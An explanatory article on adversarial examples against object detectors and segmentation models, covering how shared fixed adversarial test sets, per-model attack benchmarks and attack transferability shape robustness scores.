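# Shared adversarial test sets for object detection and segmentation, and the role of attack transferability

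## Object detection, segmentation and adversarial examples

Object detection means finding the objects in an image and naming each one. Image segmentation means labelling an image pixel by pixel. Neural networks do both in driving systems, video surveillance and medical imaging, and both kinds of network can fail badly on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. A shared adversarial test set is a published collection of images, altered or chosen to make vision models fail, on which anyone can score a detector or a segmentation model. Interpreting such a score requires some knowledge of what these models output, how researchers grade the output, and how an attacker computes the alteration.

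### Boxes, masks and pixel labels

An object detector takes an image and outputs a list of the objects it detects. Each entry has a bounding box (a rectangle defined by four numbers), a class such as "dog", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The list can have any length, including zero.

*Panoptic Segmentation* (Kirillov, He and colleagues, 2018) compares the two main forms of segmentation. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel but does not separate objects of the same class, so two dogs lying together form a single region labelled "dog". It covers both "stuff" (grass, sky, road) and countable "things". Instance segmentation covers only things and outputs a separate mask for each object, with a class and a confidence score. These masks may overlap. Instance segmentation is in effect detection with outlines instead of rectangles, and researchers evaluate it in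 almost the same way.

### Families of detector

Nearly every detector starts with a backbone, the part of the network that extracts image features. Developers usually train the backbone on image classification before adapting it to detection, so detectors with different later stages may still share much of their early processing.

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard two-stage detector. The first stage is a small network called a region proposal network. At each position on a grid over the image, it considers nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. It gives each anchor an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains an object of any class, and a correction to its position and size. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels yields about 20,000 anchors. The second stage takes the best of the corrected boxes, called proposals,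 assigns each a class and adjusts its position and size again.

Many of these proposals cover the same object. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box, discarding every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeating with the remaining boxes. In Faster R-CNN, this step leaves about 2,000 proposals per image.

One-stage detectors skip the proposals. A familiar example is YOLO, from *You Only Look Once* (2015), which divides the image into a grid and assigns each object to the cell that contains its centre. In a single pass, the network predicts several boxes with confidences and one set of class probabilities for each cell. Duplicate detections still arise, so YOLO models also rely on non-maximum suppression.

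DETR, introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), needs no separate step to remove duplicate boxes. It passes the output of an ordinary backbone to a transformer, a type of network in which each part of the input can draw on every other part. The transformer also receives a fixed number of learned vectors called object queries, and each query produces either one box with a class or the label "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every true object with exactly one prediction, so the network learns not to output duplicates. The boundaries between detector families are loose. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) groups DETR with one-stage detectors because it also predicts objects directly.

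Because of these differences, an attack on one detector may target a component that another lacks. R-AP disrupts the region proposal network, which YOLOv3 does not have. Daedalus shrinks the predicted boxes until they no longer overlap, so non-maximum suppression keeps them all. DETR does not use non-maximum suppression.

### Grading the output

Detection metrics are based on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that a predicted box shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A prediction is a true positive if its class is right and its IoU with a true box reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5. Any other prediction is a false positive, including a second box on an object that has already been matched. A true object without a correct box is a false negative. Precision is the share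 of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found.

Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall for a single class. The grader sorts all predictions of that class by confidence, works down the list, and records precision and recall after each entry. It then smooths the resulting curve by replacing the precision at each recall level with the highest precision at that level or any higher one. AP is the area under the smoothed curve. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes.

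*A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*, by Padilla, Netto and da Silva, defines the terms this way, but usage differs. The benchmark for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object categories (and the source of the images in one released adversarial set), averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. This produces much lower scores than a single threshold of 0.5. In the figures that Padilla and colleagues collect, YOLOv3 scores 57.9 on COCO at that threshold and 33.0 on the ten-threshold average. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, by Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), reserves the name mAP for an average over thresholds and uses AP for the average over classes. Two papers can therefore report "mAP" scores that are not comparable.

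Semantic segmentation is scored by pixels rather than by matching boxes. For each class, the grader divides the number of pixels that both the model and the human annotators assigned to that class by the number that either assigned to it. The average of these ratios over all classes is the mean intersection over union (mIoU).

Suppose an image shows two dogs and a car, and an attack makes the detector miss one dog and mislabel the car. Every box the detector outputs overlaps its object with an IoU above 0.5.

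| Object | Output on the clean image | Output on the attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Dog A | dog, confidence 0.95 | dog, confidence 0.85 |
| Dog B | dog, confidence 0.80 | nothing |
| Car | car, confidence 0.90 | truck, confidence 0.70 |

On the clean image both classes have an AP of 1, so the mAP is 1. On the attacked image the one remaining dog prediction is correct, so precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5 and 0 beyond it, which gives an AP of 0.5. The car class has no predictions left, so its AP is 0 and the mAP falls to 0.25. (An older rule, which samples the precision-recall curve at 11 recall levels, gives 6/11 for the dogs and an mAP of 0.27.) The truck box is also a false positive for the class "truck". This doesn't change the mAP here because the image contains no trucks, but in a full test set one relabelled object like this would lower the AP for trucks as well as for cars.

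Suppose a semantic segmentation model is given the same image, which has 10,000 pixels: 1,000 for each dog, 2,000 for the car and 6,000 for the background. After the attack, the model labels dog B as background and the car as truck. The IoU is 1,000/2,000 = 0.5 for dogs, 0 for cars and 6,000/7,000 = 0.86 for background, so the mIoU over these three classes drops from 1 to 0.45. The high background IoU raises this mean, an effect that detection metrics don't have.

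### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the predictions depart from the truth. An attacker reverses this. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker adjusts the image to raise the loss. Write x for the clean image, y for the correct answer, θ for the weights and L for the loss. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ, the change to add to the image, that solves

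maximise L(x + δ, θ, y)  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

and x + δ is the adversarial example. The expression ‖δ‖∞ denotes the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the most that this change may be.

A colour image stores three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. An epsilon of 8 lets an attacker change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and an epsilon of 16 to anything from 104 to 136. These shifts are about 3% and 6% of the full range. In papers that rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, the same limits appear as 0.031 and 0.063. Either shift would be trivial on one pixel, but the attacker may alter every pixel at once, and a 1000 by 600 image has 1.8 million values.

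The standard way to search for δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and every value moves by the same small step α. The projection Π then brings any value that is more than ε from the original back to that limit. Taking a single step of size ε gives the fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered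 tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But their evidence comes from classifiers of very small images, and a detector's loss is more complicated because it usually adds up separate terms for objectness, box position and class.

PGD also works against object detectors. In *TOG*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) used it to attack a YOLOv3 model on PASCAL VOC, a 20-class photograph dataset. Ten steps of about 2 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, with a perturbation budget of about 8, reduced the model's mAP from 83.43% to 0.31%.

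Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, had earlier attacked both tasks with one method. They treated every pixel or region proposal as a separate classification problem, assigned each a wrong label, and perturbed the image so that the network would predict all the wrong labels at once. Detection was harder because a perturbed image produces new proposals that the attack never considered. They therefore loosened non-maximum suppression while computing the attack, which raised the number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. One segmentation network fell from 65.49% mIoU to 4.09%, and one Faster R-CNN model fell from 69.14% mAP to 5.92%. As a control, they randomly shuffled the same perturbations and added them back to the images. The scores barely moved (65.47% and 68.68%), so the damage came from the pattern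 of the perturbations and not merely their strength.

A stated epsilon needs checking against the finished images because attacks apply it differently. Winter and colleagues found that EBAD, an attack that draws on several models at once, uses epsilon as a strict limit on the final image, while CAA applies it only to each step. A third attack, OSFD, changed pixel values by up to 7 when epsilon was set to 5. The largest pixel change also does not track what people notice. OSFD had a smaller maximum change than EBAD at an epsilon of 10, but scored 0.19 to EBAD's 0.11 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference built on neural-network features.

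### What the attacker knows

PGD needs gradients, which require access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge but may be able to query the target and observe its outputs, or compute the perturbation on a surrogate model that the attacker does have. The perturbation's transferability is the extent to which it also harms the target.

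Grey-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks, for instance when the attacker knows the target's architecture but not its weights. Researchers don't always agree on how to classify an attack. Winter and colleagues class EBAD as grey-box because it uses the target's loss after each query to refine its perturbation, while Nguyen and colleagues list it as black-box.

### Ways to fail, and what counts as success

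A classifier gives one answer per image, and an attack either makes that answer wrong or fails. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, defines the usual attack success rate as the percentage of adversarial examples that the model misclassifies.

A detector can miss objects, which lowers recall, or report objects that are not there, which lowers precision. It can also find an object but give it the wrong class or put the box in the wrong place. Some attacks target one of these failures and others any mixture; a few flood non-maximum suppression with so many false boxes that the detector slows down. A low mAP does not show which failure occurred. Against the YOLOv3 model above, Chow and colleagues' object-hiding attack reduced mAP to 0.31%, their object-inventing attack to 1.41%, and the stronger of two relabelling attacks to 1.73%.

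Some failures barely affect mAP. If a detector correctly finds both dogs from the earlier example but adds a phantom dog with lower confidence than either, the AP for dogs stays at 1. If the phantom has higher confidence than both, the AP falls to 0.67. A shifted box is just as easy to overlook. If its IoU drops from 0.90 to 0.70, the box still passes at a threshold of 0.5, but it passes only five of COCO's ten thresholds instead of nine.

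Whether an attack appears to succeed also depends on the confidence cut-off below which the detector discards predictions, which is chosen by whoever deploys it. In one test in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024), a perturbed image produced no detections at a cut-off of 0.50, but at 0.25 the detector still found objects, though inaccurately. Suppose that dog B's box, instead of vanishing, had dropped to a confidence of 0.30. The attack would have hidden the dog at a cut-off of 0.50, but the AP would not change if the grader keeps low-confidence predictions, because AP uses confidence only to rank predictions and no false one ranks above dog B's box.

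Researchers have responded by writing their own rules for success, and the rules conflict. Nguyen and colleagues cite one hiding attack that counts as successful only if it suppresses every box in the image. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), which concerns pedestrians and self-driving cars, proposes that hiding one person is enough, provided that no predicted box overlaps that person at all. EBAD's rule requires the detector to give the chosen object the attacker's chosen label, with an IoU above 0.3. The attack on the dogs and the car fails under the first rule and succeeds under the second, if the second is extended to dogs. Under EBAD's rule, the result depends on whether the attacker chose the label "truck".

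Winter and colleagues prefer to keep mAP and add two scores that separate errors in finding objects from errors in naming them. The first is AP with all classes merged, which ignores naming errors. The second is the share of true objects that the detector both finds and names correctly. The attacked image has an mAP of 0.25. It scores 0.67 on the first measure, because the detector still finds the car it mislabels, and 0.33 on the second.

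## What a shared adversarial test set is and what its scores can show

Researchers who have attacked a detector can release the attack code, so that others can repeat the attack on their own models, or they can release the attacked images. Released images form a fixed test set, which is made or collected once and given unchanged to every model. Scoring a model then only requires running it on the images and computing mAP or mIoU.

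### The parts of a fixed test set

A fixed test set consists of perturbed images, their original labels, and a record of the surrogate model, attack and perturbation budget used to make them. The labels from the clean images still apply because a small perturbation does not change what a person sees. Without the record, a low score is hard to interpret, because a reader cannot tell whether the low-scoring model, or a closely related model, was the surrogate.

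The earliest sets of this kind were for image classification, and one of them shows the problem with not documenting how the images were made. *DAmageNet* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) released 96,020 altered photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Each image is in a folder named after its correct label, and its file name gives the index of the original photograph, so a user can fetch the clean version and subtract it to recover the perturbation. But the paper left the description of the attack to a later publication and named no surrogate. Five of the 15 classifiers in its results have an error rate of 100.0%. We would expect that rate if the five were surrogates, or if the makers had kept only the images that fooled them. Chen and colleagues wrote that they did not access the tested networks while making the images, but nobody can check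 this from the release.

Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*, supplied such a record for a different set of images under the same name, so a score on DAmageNet means little without the year. The 2020 set holds 50,000 images, one for each photograph in ImageNet's validation set, and the surrogate is VGG19, an older convolutional classifier. The attack uses a heat map that shows how much each pixel contributes to the score of a given class. The group expected the attack to transfer because these maps look alike across networks. It alters the image to weaken the map for the correct class relative to the map for the runner-up, while also raising the ordinary classification loss. Epsilon was 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the attack stopped once the root mean square change per pixel value passed 7. The average in the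 finished set is 7.23, against about 3.8 in the 2019 release.

### Attack code, per-model benchmarks and corruption sets

Attack code computes new perturbations for whatever model the user supplies, and its results depend on the user's choices, such as the number of steps and the loss. A per-model benchmark fixes those choices in advance and runs the attack separately against each model. The models in its ranking are therefore tested on different adversarial examples, although these are all made from the same clean photographs.

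A set of random corruptions is fixed, like an adversarial test set, but nobody chose the corruptions to hurt a particular model. ImageNet-C, for example, applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. Its scores measure how well a model performs on images with ordinary degradation, whereas adversarial examples come from a search for changes that cause errors. Adversarial changes can do much more damage than random ones of the same size. When Xie and colleagues randomly shuffled their adversarial perturbations, the damage almost disappeared.

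Resistance to corruption doesn't seem to predict resistance to attack either. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which benchmarks attacks per model, found no correlation between detectors' scores under attack and their scores under corruption. This evidence is limited because the comparison used each detector's worst result over all corruptions, and those results were so low that they left little variation to correlate.

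### The argument from transfer

The main objection to fixed adversarial sets follows from how people make them:

1. The makers finish the images before they see the model under test.
2. They compute the perturbations on other models, the surrogates.
3. Therefore any harm that the perturbations do to the model under test is harm that has transferred from the surrogates.
4. Therefore, if attacks transfer poorly from those surrogates to most other models, the set tests little besides its own surrogates.

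The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but how poorly attacks transfer is an empirical question, and for detectors there was reason to worry from the start. Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance Attack on Detectors*, reported that most earlier attacks with imperceptible perturbations had lowered the mAP of unseen detectors by only 5 to 10%. Their own attack, which they used to make a detection set called AOCO, transferred much better but still unevenly. Images computed on YOLOv3 cut that model's mAP from 33.4 to 0.7, while the mAP of EfficientDet, which was not used to compute them, fell from 53.9 to 35.0.

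In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2023) computed adversarial patches on three surrogate image classifiers and pasted them onto ImageNet photographs. ResNet18, which was one of the surrogates, and GoogLeNet, which was not, both classify 69.7% of the clean photographs correctly. With the patches, ResNet18's accuracy fell to 28.9% and GoogLeNet's to 46.9%. This 18-point gap is consistent with patches doing more harm to the models they were computed on, though differences in the two networks' designs may explain part of it.

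The argument assumes that the perturbations come from models other than the one under test, so it does not always hold for sets that store a separate attack for each of several known detectors. APDE, a set of patched images from *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), stores patches computed on each of 11 detectors, so testing one of those 11 on its own patches measures a white-box attack. The argument still applies to any other detector, and arguably to a retrained copy of one of the 11, because the stored patch was computed on the old weights.

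The argument also does not apply to sets of unmodified photographs, such as ImageNet-A and ObjectNet for classifiers or NAO for detectors, because they contain no perturbations to transfer. ObjectNet, for instance, shows objects against random backgrounds and from random viewpoints. A similar objection can still arise if the makers selected photographs because a particular model failed on them, since that model then plays much the same role as a surrogate.

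### Why a good score proves less than a bad one

A model is robust on an image, for a given budget, if it gives the right answer under every perturbation within that budget. A fixed set supplies a single perturbation for each image. Write δₛ for the perturbation computed on the surrogate, and θ for the weights of the model under test. Provided that δₛ stays within the budget,

L(x + δₛ, θ, y) ≤ max L(x + δ, θ, y)  over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

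The right-hand side is the largest loss that any attacker could cause within the budget, so the loss on the stored image cannot exceed it. Likewise, a model's mAP on a fixed set cannot be lower than its mAP under the worst perturbations of the same size, and it may be much higher.

A score on a shared adversarial test set can show that a model is vulnerable, but it can't show on its own that the model is robust. A large drop in score reveals a real weakness, because each failure is an image within the perturbation budget that the model gets wrong. The drop must exceed the one on a noise control, which is the same images with non-adversarial noise, since ordinary degradation also lowers accuracy. If the score hardly drops, the model may be robust, the surrogate model used to craft the attack may have been too different from it, or the attack may have been weak.

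The 2020 DAmageNet paper contains the data for a direct test. Chen and colleagues ran the same PGD attack, with the same budget, on each of five classifiers and tested the resulting images on the other four. They used five random draws of 200 ImageNet photographs and excluded any that the tested model already misclassified. The table gives the error rates for three of the classifiers.

| Model on which PGD computed the images | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | VGG19 |
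|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 27.3% | 32.7% | 40.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 46.8% | 67.8% | 54.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 41.5% | 100.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG19 | 63.1% | 87.1% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 98.1% | 42.7% | 43.6% |

ResNet-152 gets 98.1% of the images wrong when PGD attacks it directly, but almost three quarters of them right when PGD generates them by attacking Inception v3. The budget is the same in both cases, and only the attacked model differs. Someone who had only the Inception v3 images might well call ResNet-152 fairly robust.

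The ranking of the models, like their scores, changes with the surrogate. DenseNet-121 does better than VGG19 on the images from Inception v3 and worse on those from ResNet-50. These differences reflect how closely each network resembles the surrogate in the respects that matter for transfer. They can hardly reflect worst-case robustness at this budget, because all three networks fail almost completely under direct attack.

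On the finished DAmageNet, all 13 ordinary classifiers tested, including the surrogate VGG19, had error rates above 86%, up from between 18% and 39% on clean images. Five networks that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples, so that the model learns to resist them) did somewhat better, with error rates between 70.7% and 82.2%. One more network, which combines adversarial training with layers that filter noise out of its internal features, went from 32.2% on clean images to only 35.4%. This result is informative because every other network misclassified most of the same images. Chen and colleagues call the network's robustness promising, and the data support no stronger claim, since ResNet-152 also seemed fairly robust until it was attacked directly.

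### Adaptive attacks

The gap between transferred and direct attacks widens when a model has a defence, which is a component or procedure added to weaken attacks. For example, a filter may find an adversarial patch and black it out before the image reaches the detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses full knowledge of the defence to design a perturbation that gets past it and still fools the model. A fixed test set cannot contain adaptive attacks on defences invented after its release, and most sets contain none at all because their makers computed the perturbations on undefended surrogates.

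Zheng and colleagues tested defences for person detectors against adaptive attacks, with results that depended on how each defence works. LGS smooths regions where pixel values vary sharply, so an attacker can add a smoothness term to the loss to make the patch stand out less. SAC locates patches with a segmentation network and was also easy to bypass. PAD held up well. It relies on SAM, a large general-purpose segmentation model, and on differences in meaning between a patch and its surroundings, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain. DIFFender uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing random noise, and its randomness hampers the attacker in a similar way.

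Two other defences, Jedi and Zmask, look for properties that patches seem to need. Jedi searches for image regions with high entropy (roughly, little regularity), and Zmask for unusually strong activations inside the network. An attacker can suppress either property, but the patch then becomes much less effective. This is a better reason for confidence than there is for PAD or DIFFender, which resist attack because the optimisation is difficult. A more capable attacker might overcome that difficulty.

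Against ordinary patches, the defence NutNet kept the average precision for people at 76.5% across the 11 detectors, compared with 56.2% for DIFFender and 30.7% with no defence. However, adaptive attacks affected NutNet more than DIFFender. A ranking based on a fixed set of stored patches would reflect NutNet's 20-point lead but wouldn't measure how much of it would remain against an attacker who knew about NutNet.

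A fixed test set can still show that a defence fails. Chen and colleagues tested ResNet-50 with four defences that alter the image before classification, such as JPEG compression. The model's error on DAmageNet fell only from 93.9% to between 91.9% and 93.1%, depending on the defence. The images were made without accounting for these defences, so an attacker would not need to adapt to them.

Even these figures need a control, namely the error rate on clean images with the defence in place. On the noise-filtering network, randomisation, one of the four defences, raised the error rate from 35.4% to 55.5%. That rise could come from the defence itself rather than from any help it gives the attack. In a related experiment with the same network and defence, images from three different attacks all produced error rates between 44.4% and 44.6%, up from about 18%. The defence probably caused most of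 that increase, since attacks of different strength would not otherwise produce nearly the same error rate.

### Attacking each model directly: SemSegBench and DetecBench

The obvious remedy for weak transfer is to attack each model directly instead of reusing stored images. SemSegBench does this for semantic segmentation and DetecBench for object detection. SemSegBench covers 76 models in 2,052 evaluations, and DetecBench covers 61 models in 4,087. Many of these evaluations use corrupted images rather than attacks. Users can look up the stored results instead of repeating the computation.

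*SemSegBench & DetecBench* attacks the segmentation models with PGD and two variants designed for pixel labelling. SegPGD first gives more weight to the pixels that the model still labels correctly, then shifts the weight to those it gets wrong. CosPGD scales each pixel's loss by how closely the prediction agrees with the true label, which concentrates the attack on pixels that are still labelled correctly. The paper attacks the detectors with the fast gradient sign method, PGD, and BIM, which is PGD without the random starting point. Its main comparison uses each model's worst score over the iterative attacks, after 20 steps at an epsilon of 8/255 (8 on the 0 to 255 scale).

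At that budget, CosPGD brought almost every segmentation model close to an mIoU of zero on all three datasets where the researchers used it. In figures they collected from earlier work, PSPNet, a widely used segmentation model, scored 76.9% on clean images. After ten steps of BIM it scored 4.14%, after SegPGD 1.88%, and after CosPGD 0.13%.

This shows that the models are vulnerable, but not much about which are more vulnerable. A test can rank models only if the differences between their scores are larger than the measurement noise. If one model scores 0.1% and another 0.3%, both have failed almost completely, and their order could change with the random starting point of the attack. For the same reason, such scores are no use for studying correlations with model size or clean accuracy. The researchers describe the attacks at 8/255 as too strong for that kind of analysis. A second set of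 attacks limited the overall size of the perturbation (the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes) instead of the largest single change. Scores under these attacks varied enough to show a strong correlation between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack.

A budget of 8/255 can still separate models trained to resist attack from ordinary ones. Two adversarially trained versions of PSPNet kept 17.1% and 23.0% mIoU under CosPGD at that budget. Ordinary models keep too little accuracy there for the test to tell them apart.

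Fixed sets can have the same problem. On clean images, NASNetLarge, a large classifier, has an error rate of 17.8% and ResNet-152 one of 28.7%. On DAmageNet, a fixed set from 2020, their error rates are 86.3% and 86.8%, so the gap between them shrinks from 10.9 percentage points to 0.5. If transfer is weak, every model stays near its clean score, and the ranking mostly repeats the one on clean images.

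#### Why the benchmarks use generic attacks

DetecBench uses none of the many attacks written specifically for detectors, and gives fairness across architectures as the reason. An attack on region proposals doesn't work on a detector that has none, and adapting each attack to each of 61 models would be laborious and leave doubt about whether the adaptations were equally good. Generic attacks such as BIM and PGD avoid this problem because they need only a loss and its gradient. DetecBench also says it is more concerned with the relative performance of models than with absolute scores, and concedes that generic attacks may miss weaknesses specific to detection.

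The argument from relative performance holds only if a generic attack is about equally effective against every architecture, and their appendix describes a case where it was not. Mask2Former, a transformer-based segmentation model, appeared slightly more robust than the others under 20 steps of PGD. It could not be tested with SegPGD or CosPGD because its implementation does not provide the per-pixel loss that both attacks require. The researchers then ran PGD with 40 steps and an epsilon of only 2/255 on Mask2Former and on a version of SegFormer, another transformer-based model. SegFormer scored 3.8% mIoU and Mask2Former 0.35%. They concluded that Mask2Former is harder to attack rather than more robust. The main text still cites its greater robustness as evidence that size isn't what matters.

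Per-model benchmarks can also show that a model is vulnerable but not that it is robust. PGD on the model itself comes much closer to the worst case than a transferred image usually does, but it is still one search method with a set number of steps, and a model may survive only because that search works poorly on it. In the comparison, both models still scored close to zero at a quarter of the usual epsilon, so lowering the budget does not automatically restore a useful ranking.

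Results for detection were less uniform. A few detectors with large backbones, such as DINO and GLIP with the transformer backbone Swin-L, combined good accuracy on clean images with relatively good accuracy under attack. Across all the detectors, however, the researchers found no reliable relation between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. They infer that better detectors will not become more robust unless researchers deliberately work on robustness.

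### The case for fixed sets

The plainest argument for a fixed set is that it requires less computation. An attack with 20 steps needs 20 gradient computations per image, each of which means running the network forwards and then backwards. For the 5,000 validation images of COCO, that comes to 100,000 gradient computations per model and attack, whereas a fixed set of the same size needs only 5,000 forward runs per model. DetecBench has no score under attack for Co-DETR, one of the two best detectors on clean images, because the computing resources to attack it were not available. A fixed set would at least have provided a score for this model, which many readers would want to know about.

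Adversarial patches take even more computation, because the same patch has to work on many images and in many positions. Pintor and colleagues built ImageNet-Patch so that others wouldn't have to repeat this work. Using AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet as surrogates, they computed ten patches, each meant to make a classifier report a particular class, such as "banana" or "electric guitar". At every step they pasted the patch onto a training photograph with a random rotation of up to 22.5 degrees and a random shift of up to 68 pixels from the centre, added up the gradients from all three networks, and adjusted the patch to make the chosen class more likely. With 20 training photographs, three networks and 5,000 rounds, each patch took 300,000 gradient computations. They then applied the ten patches to 5,000 other photographs, which gives 50,000 test images. The attack is limited by the patch's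 size, here 50 by 50 pixels on an image of 224 by 224, or about 5% of the area. There is no epsilon, because the patch's pixels can take any value.

A shared set also gives every model the same inputs. When two models receive the same attacked image and only one fails, the difference lies in the models. In a benchmark that attacks each model separately, it could also lie in the attack, which may have gone well on one model and badly on the other, as apparently happened with Mask2Former. Pintor and colleagues make a related point about patches, whose optimisation needs careful tuning. A tester who tunes it badly will report a model as more robust than it is. Testers who use a fixed set avoid this error, though any bad tuning by the set's makers remains in the images.

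Some models cannot be tested with a per-model benchmark. A company may offer a detector only through an online service that returns boxes and confidences but no gradients. An attacker can estimate the gradients by sending many slightly altered images, but Chen and colleagues mention one such attack on detectors that needed over 30,000 queries, enough for the owner to notice. Stored images need one query each. Transfer is also one of the attacks the owner of such a system has most reason to expect, so a score on transferred images measures a realistic threat as well as substituting for a white-box test. The score is a lower bound on that threat, because a real attacker could choose a surrogate to suit the target, while the makers of a fixed set had to choose theirs without knowing the target.

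#### How close ImageNet-Patch comes to a direct attack

Pintor and colleagues present their set as a fast approximation to a full evaluation. They tested it on 127 classifiers and discuss 15 in detail. The table lists six of those 15, with the share of test images each model classifies correctly and the share it assigns to the class the patch was meant to produce.

| Model | Relation to the patches | Correct, clean | Correct, patched | Patch's class |
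|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | surrogate | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| ResNet18 | surrogate | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| GoogLeNet | unseen, ordinary training | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | unseen, ordinary training | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50 (Salman version) | unseen, adversarial training | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |
| Yalniz model b | unseen, much more training data | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% |

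The patches rarely made unseen models predict the intended class, but they still lowered accuracy considerably. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 almost never predicted the patch's class, yet its accuracy fell by 15.5 points. Measuring only how often the patches produce the intended class would make such models seem nearly immune.

These results do not measure how well the set approximates a direct attack, because the group did not compute patches against each unseen model for comparison. They acknowledge that attacking each model would be more accurate and describe the set as a preliminary check. The correlation of 0.85 that they report over the 127 models is between accuracy on patched images and accuracy on clean ones, so it does not measure agreement with direct attacks either.

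The correlation of 0.85 means that clean accuracy accounts for about 72% of the variation in patched accuracy (0.85 squared), so a ranking on ImageNet-Patch is largely a ranking by clean accuracy. With random patches in place of the adversarial ones, the correlation rose to 0.99. The adversarial patches therefore add variation that clean accuracy does not predict. Part of it comes from the adversarially trained models, which do better than their clean accuracy would suggest. It is still unknown whether this added variation matches what a direct attack on each model would find. Computing patches against even a dozen of the 127 models, and comparing the resulting ranking with the ImageNet-Patch ranking, would do much to answer this.

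## Why perturbations transfer between models, and methods that increase transfer

A perturbation that raises the loss of one network often raises the loss of another, even though networks with different weights compute different functions. How well the perturbation transfers depends on what the networks have in common and on how the attacker computed it, and the makers of a fixed test set control the second factor.

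### Kinds of transfer

A surrogate and a target can differ in at least five ways.

| What differs | Example of a surrogate and a target |
|---|---|
| Training data | One Faster R-CNN design trained on PASCAL VOC photographs from 2007, and the same design trained on those from 2007 and 2012 |
| Backbone | PSPNet with a 50-layer ResNet, and PSPNet with a 101-layer ResNet |
| Architecture | The detectors VFNet and FCOS, both with a 50-layer ResNet as backbone |
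| Dataset | A detector for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, and one for the 80 classes of COCO |
| Task | A Faster R-CNN detector and a segmentation network, both with the backbone VGG-16 |

Here, "different training data" means a different sample of the same kind of photograph with the same classes, while "a different dataset" means another collection with its own scenes and classes.

Researchers categorize transfer differently. Xie and colleagues distinguish cross-training, cross-network and cross-task transfer, and their cross-network category includes changes of both backbone and detector design. Winter and colleagues list cross-backbone transfer separately. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) classify a change of task as cross-domain transfer in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks. Many experiments also change several things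 at once. Moving from a Faster R-CNN with a small backbone to another detector with a 101-layer ResNet changes both backbone and architecture, so if transfer is weak, researchers can't tell from this comparison which change was responsible.

### Aligned gradients

The most precise explanation of transfer starts from a linear approximation. Write gₛ and gₜ for the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss at the clean image. Suppose the attacker moves the image straight along gₛ by a distance ε, measured by the ℓ₂ norm. The target's loss then rises by about

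Lₜ(x + δ) − Lₜ(x) ≈ ε · ‖gₜ‖₂ · cos(gₛ, gₜ)

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. A direct attack on the target has a cosine of 1, so under this approximation the cosine is the fraction of the direct attack's effect that the transferred attack achieves.

Even a small cosine matters in an image because an image has so many values. In a 1000 by 600 image, which has 1.8 million values, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.0007. A perturbation from a surrogate with a cosine of 0.05 would therefore do nearly 70 times as much damage as random noise of the same size. This would explain why Xie and colleagues' shuffled perturbations did almost no damage.

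In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues also linearised the loss and identified three factors that affect transfer: the size of the target's gradient, the alignment between the surrogate's and target's gradients, and the variance of the loss that the attacker optimises. They tested classifiers from logistic regression to neural networks, but no detectors, on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware. Attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradients were better aligned with the target's, and targets with small gradients were harder to attack.

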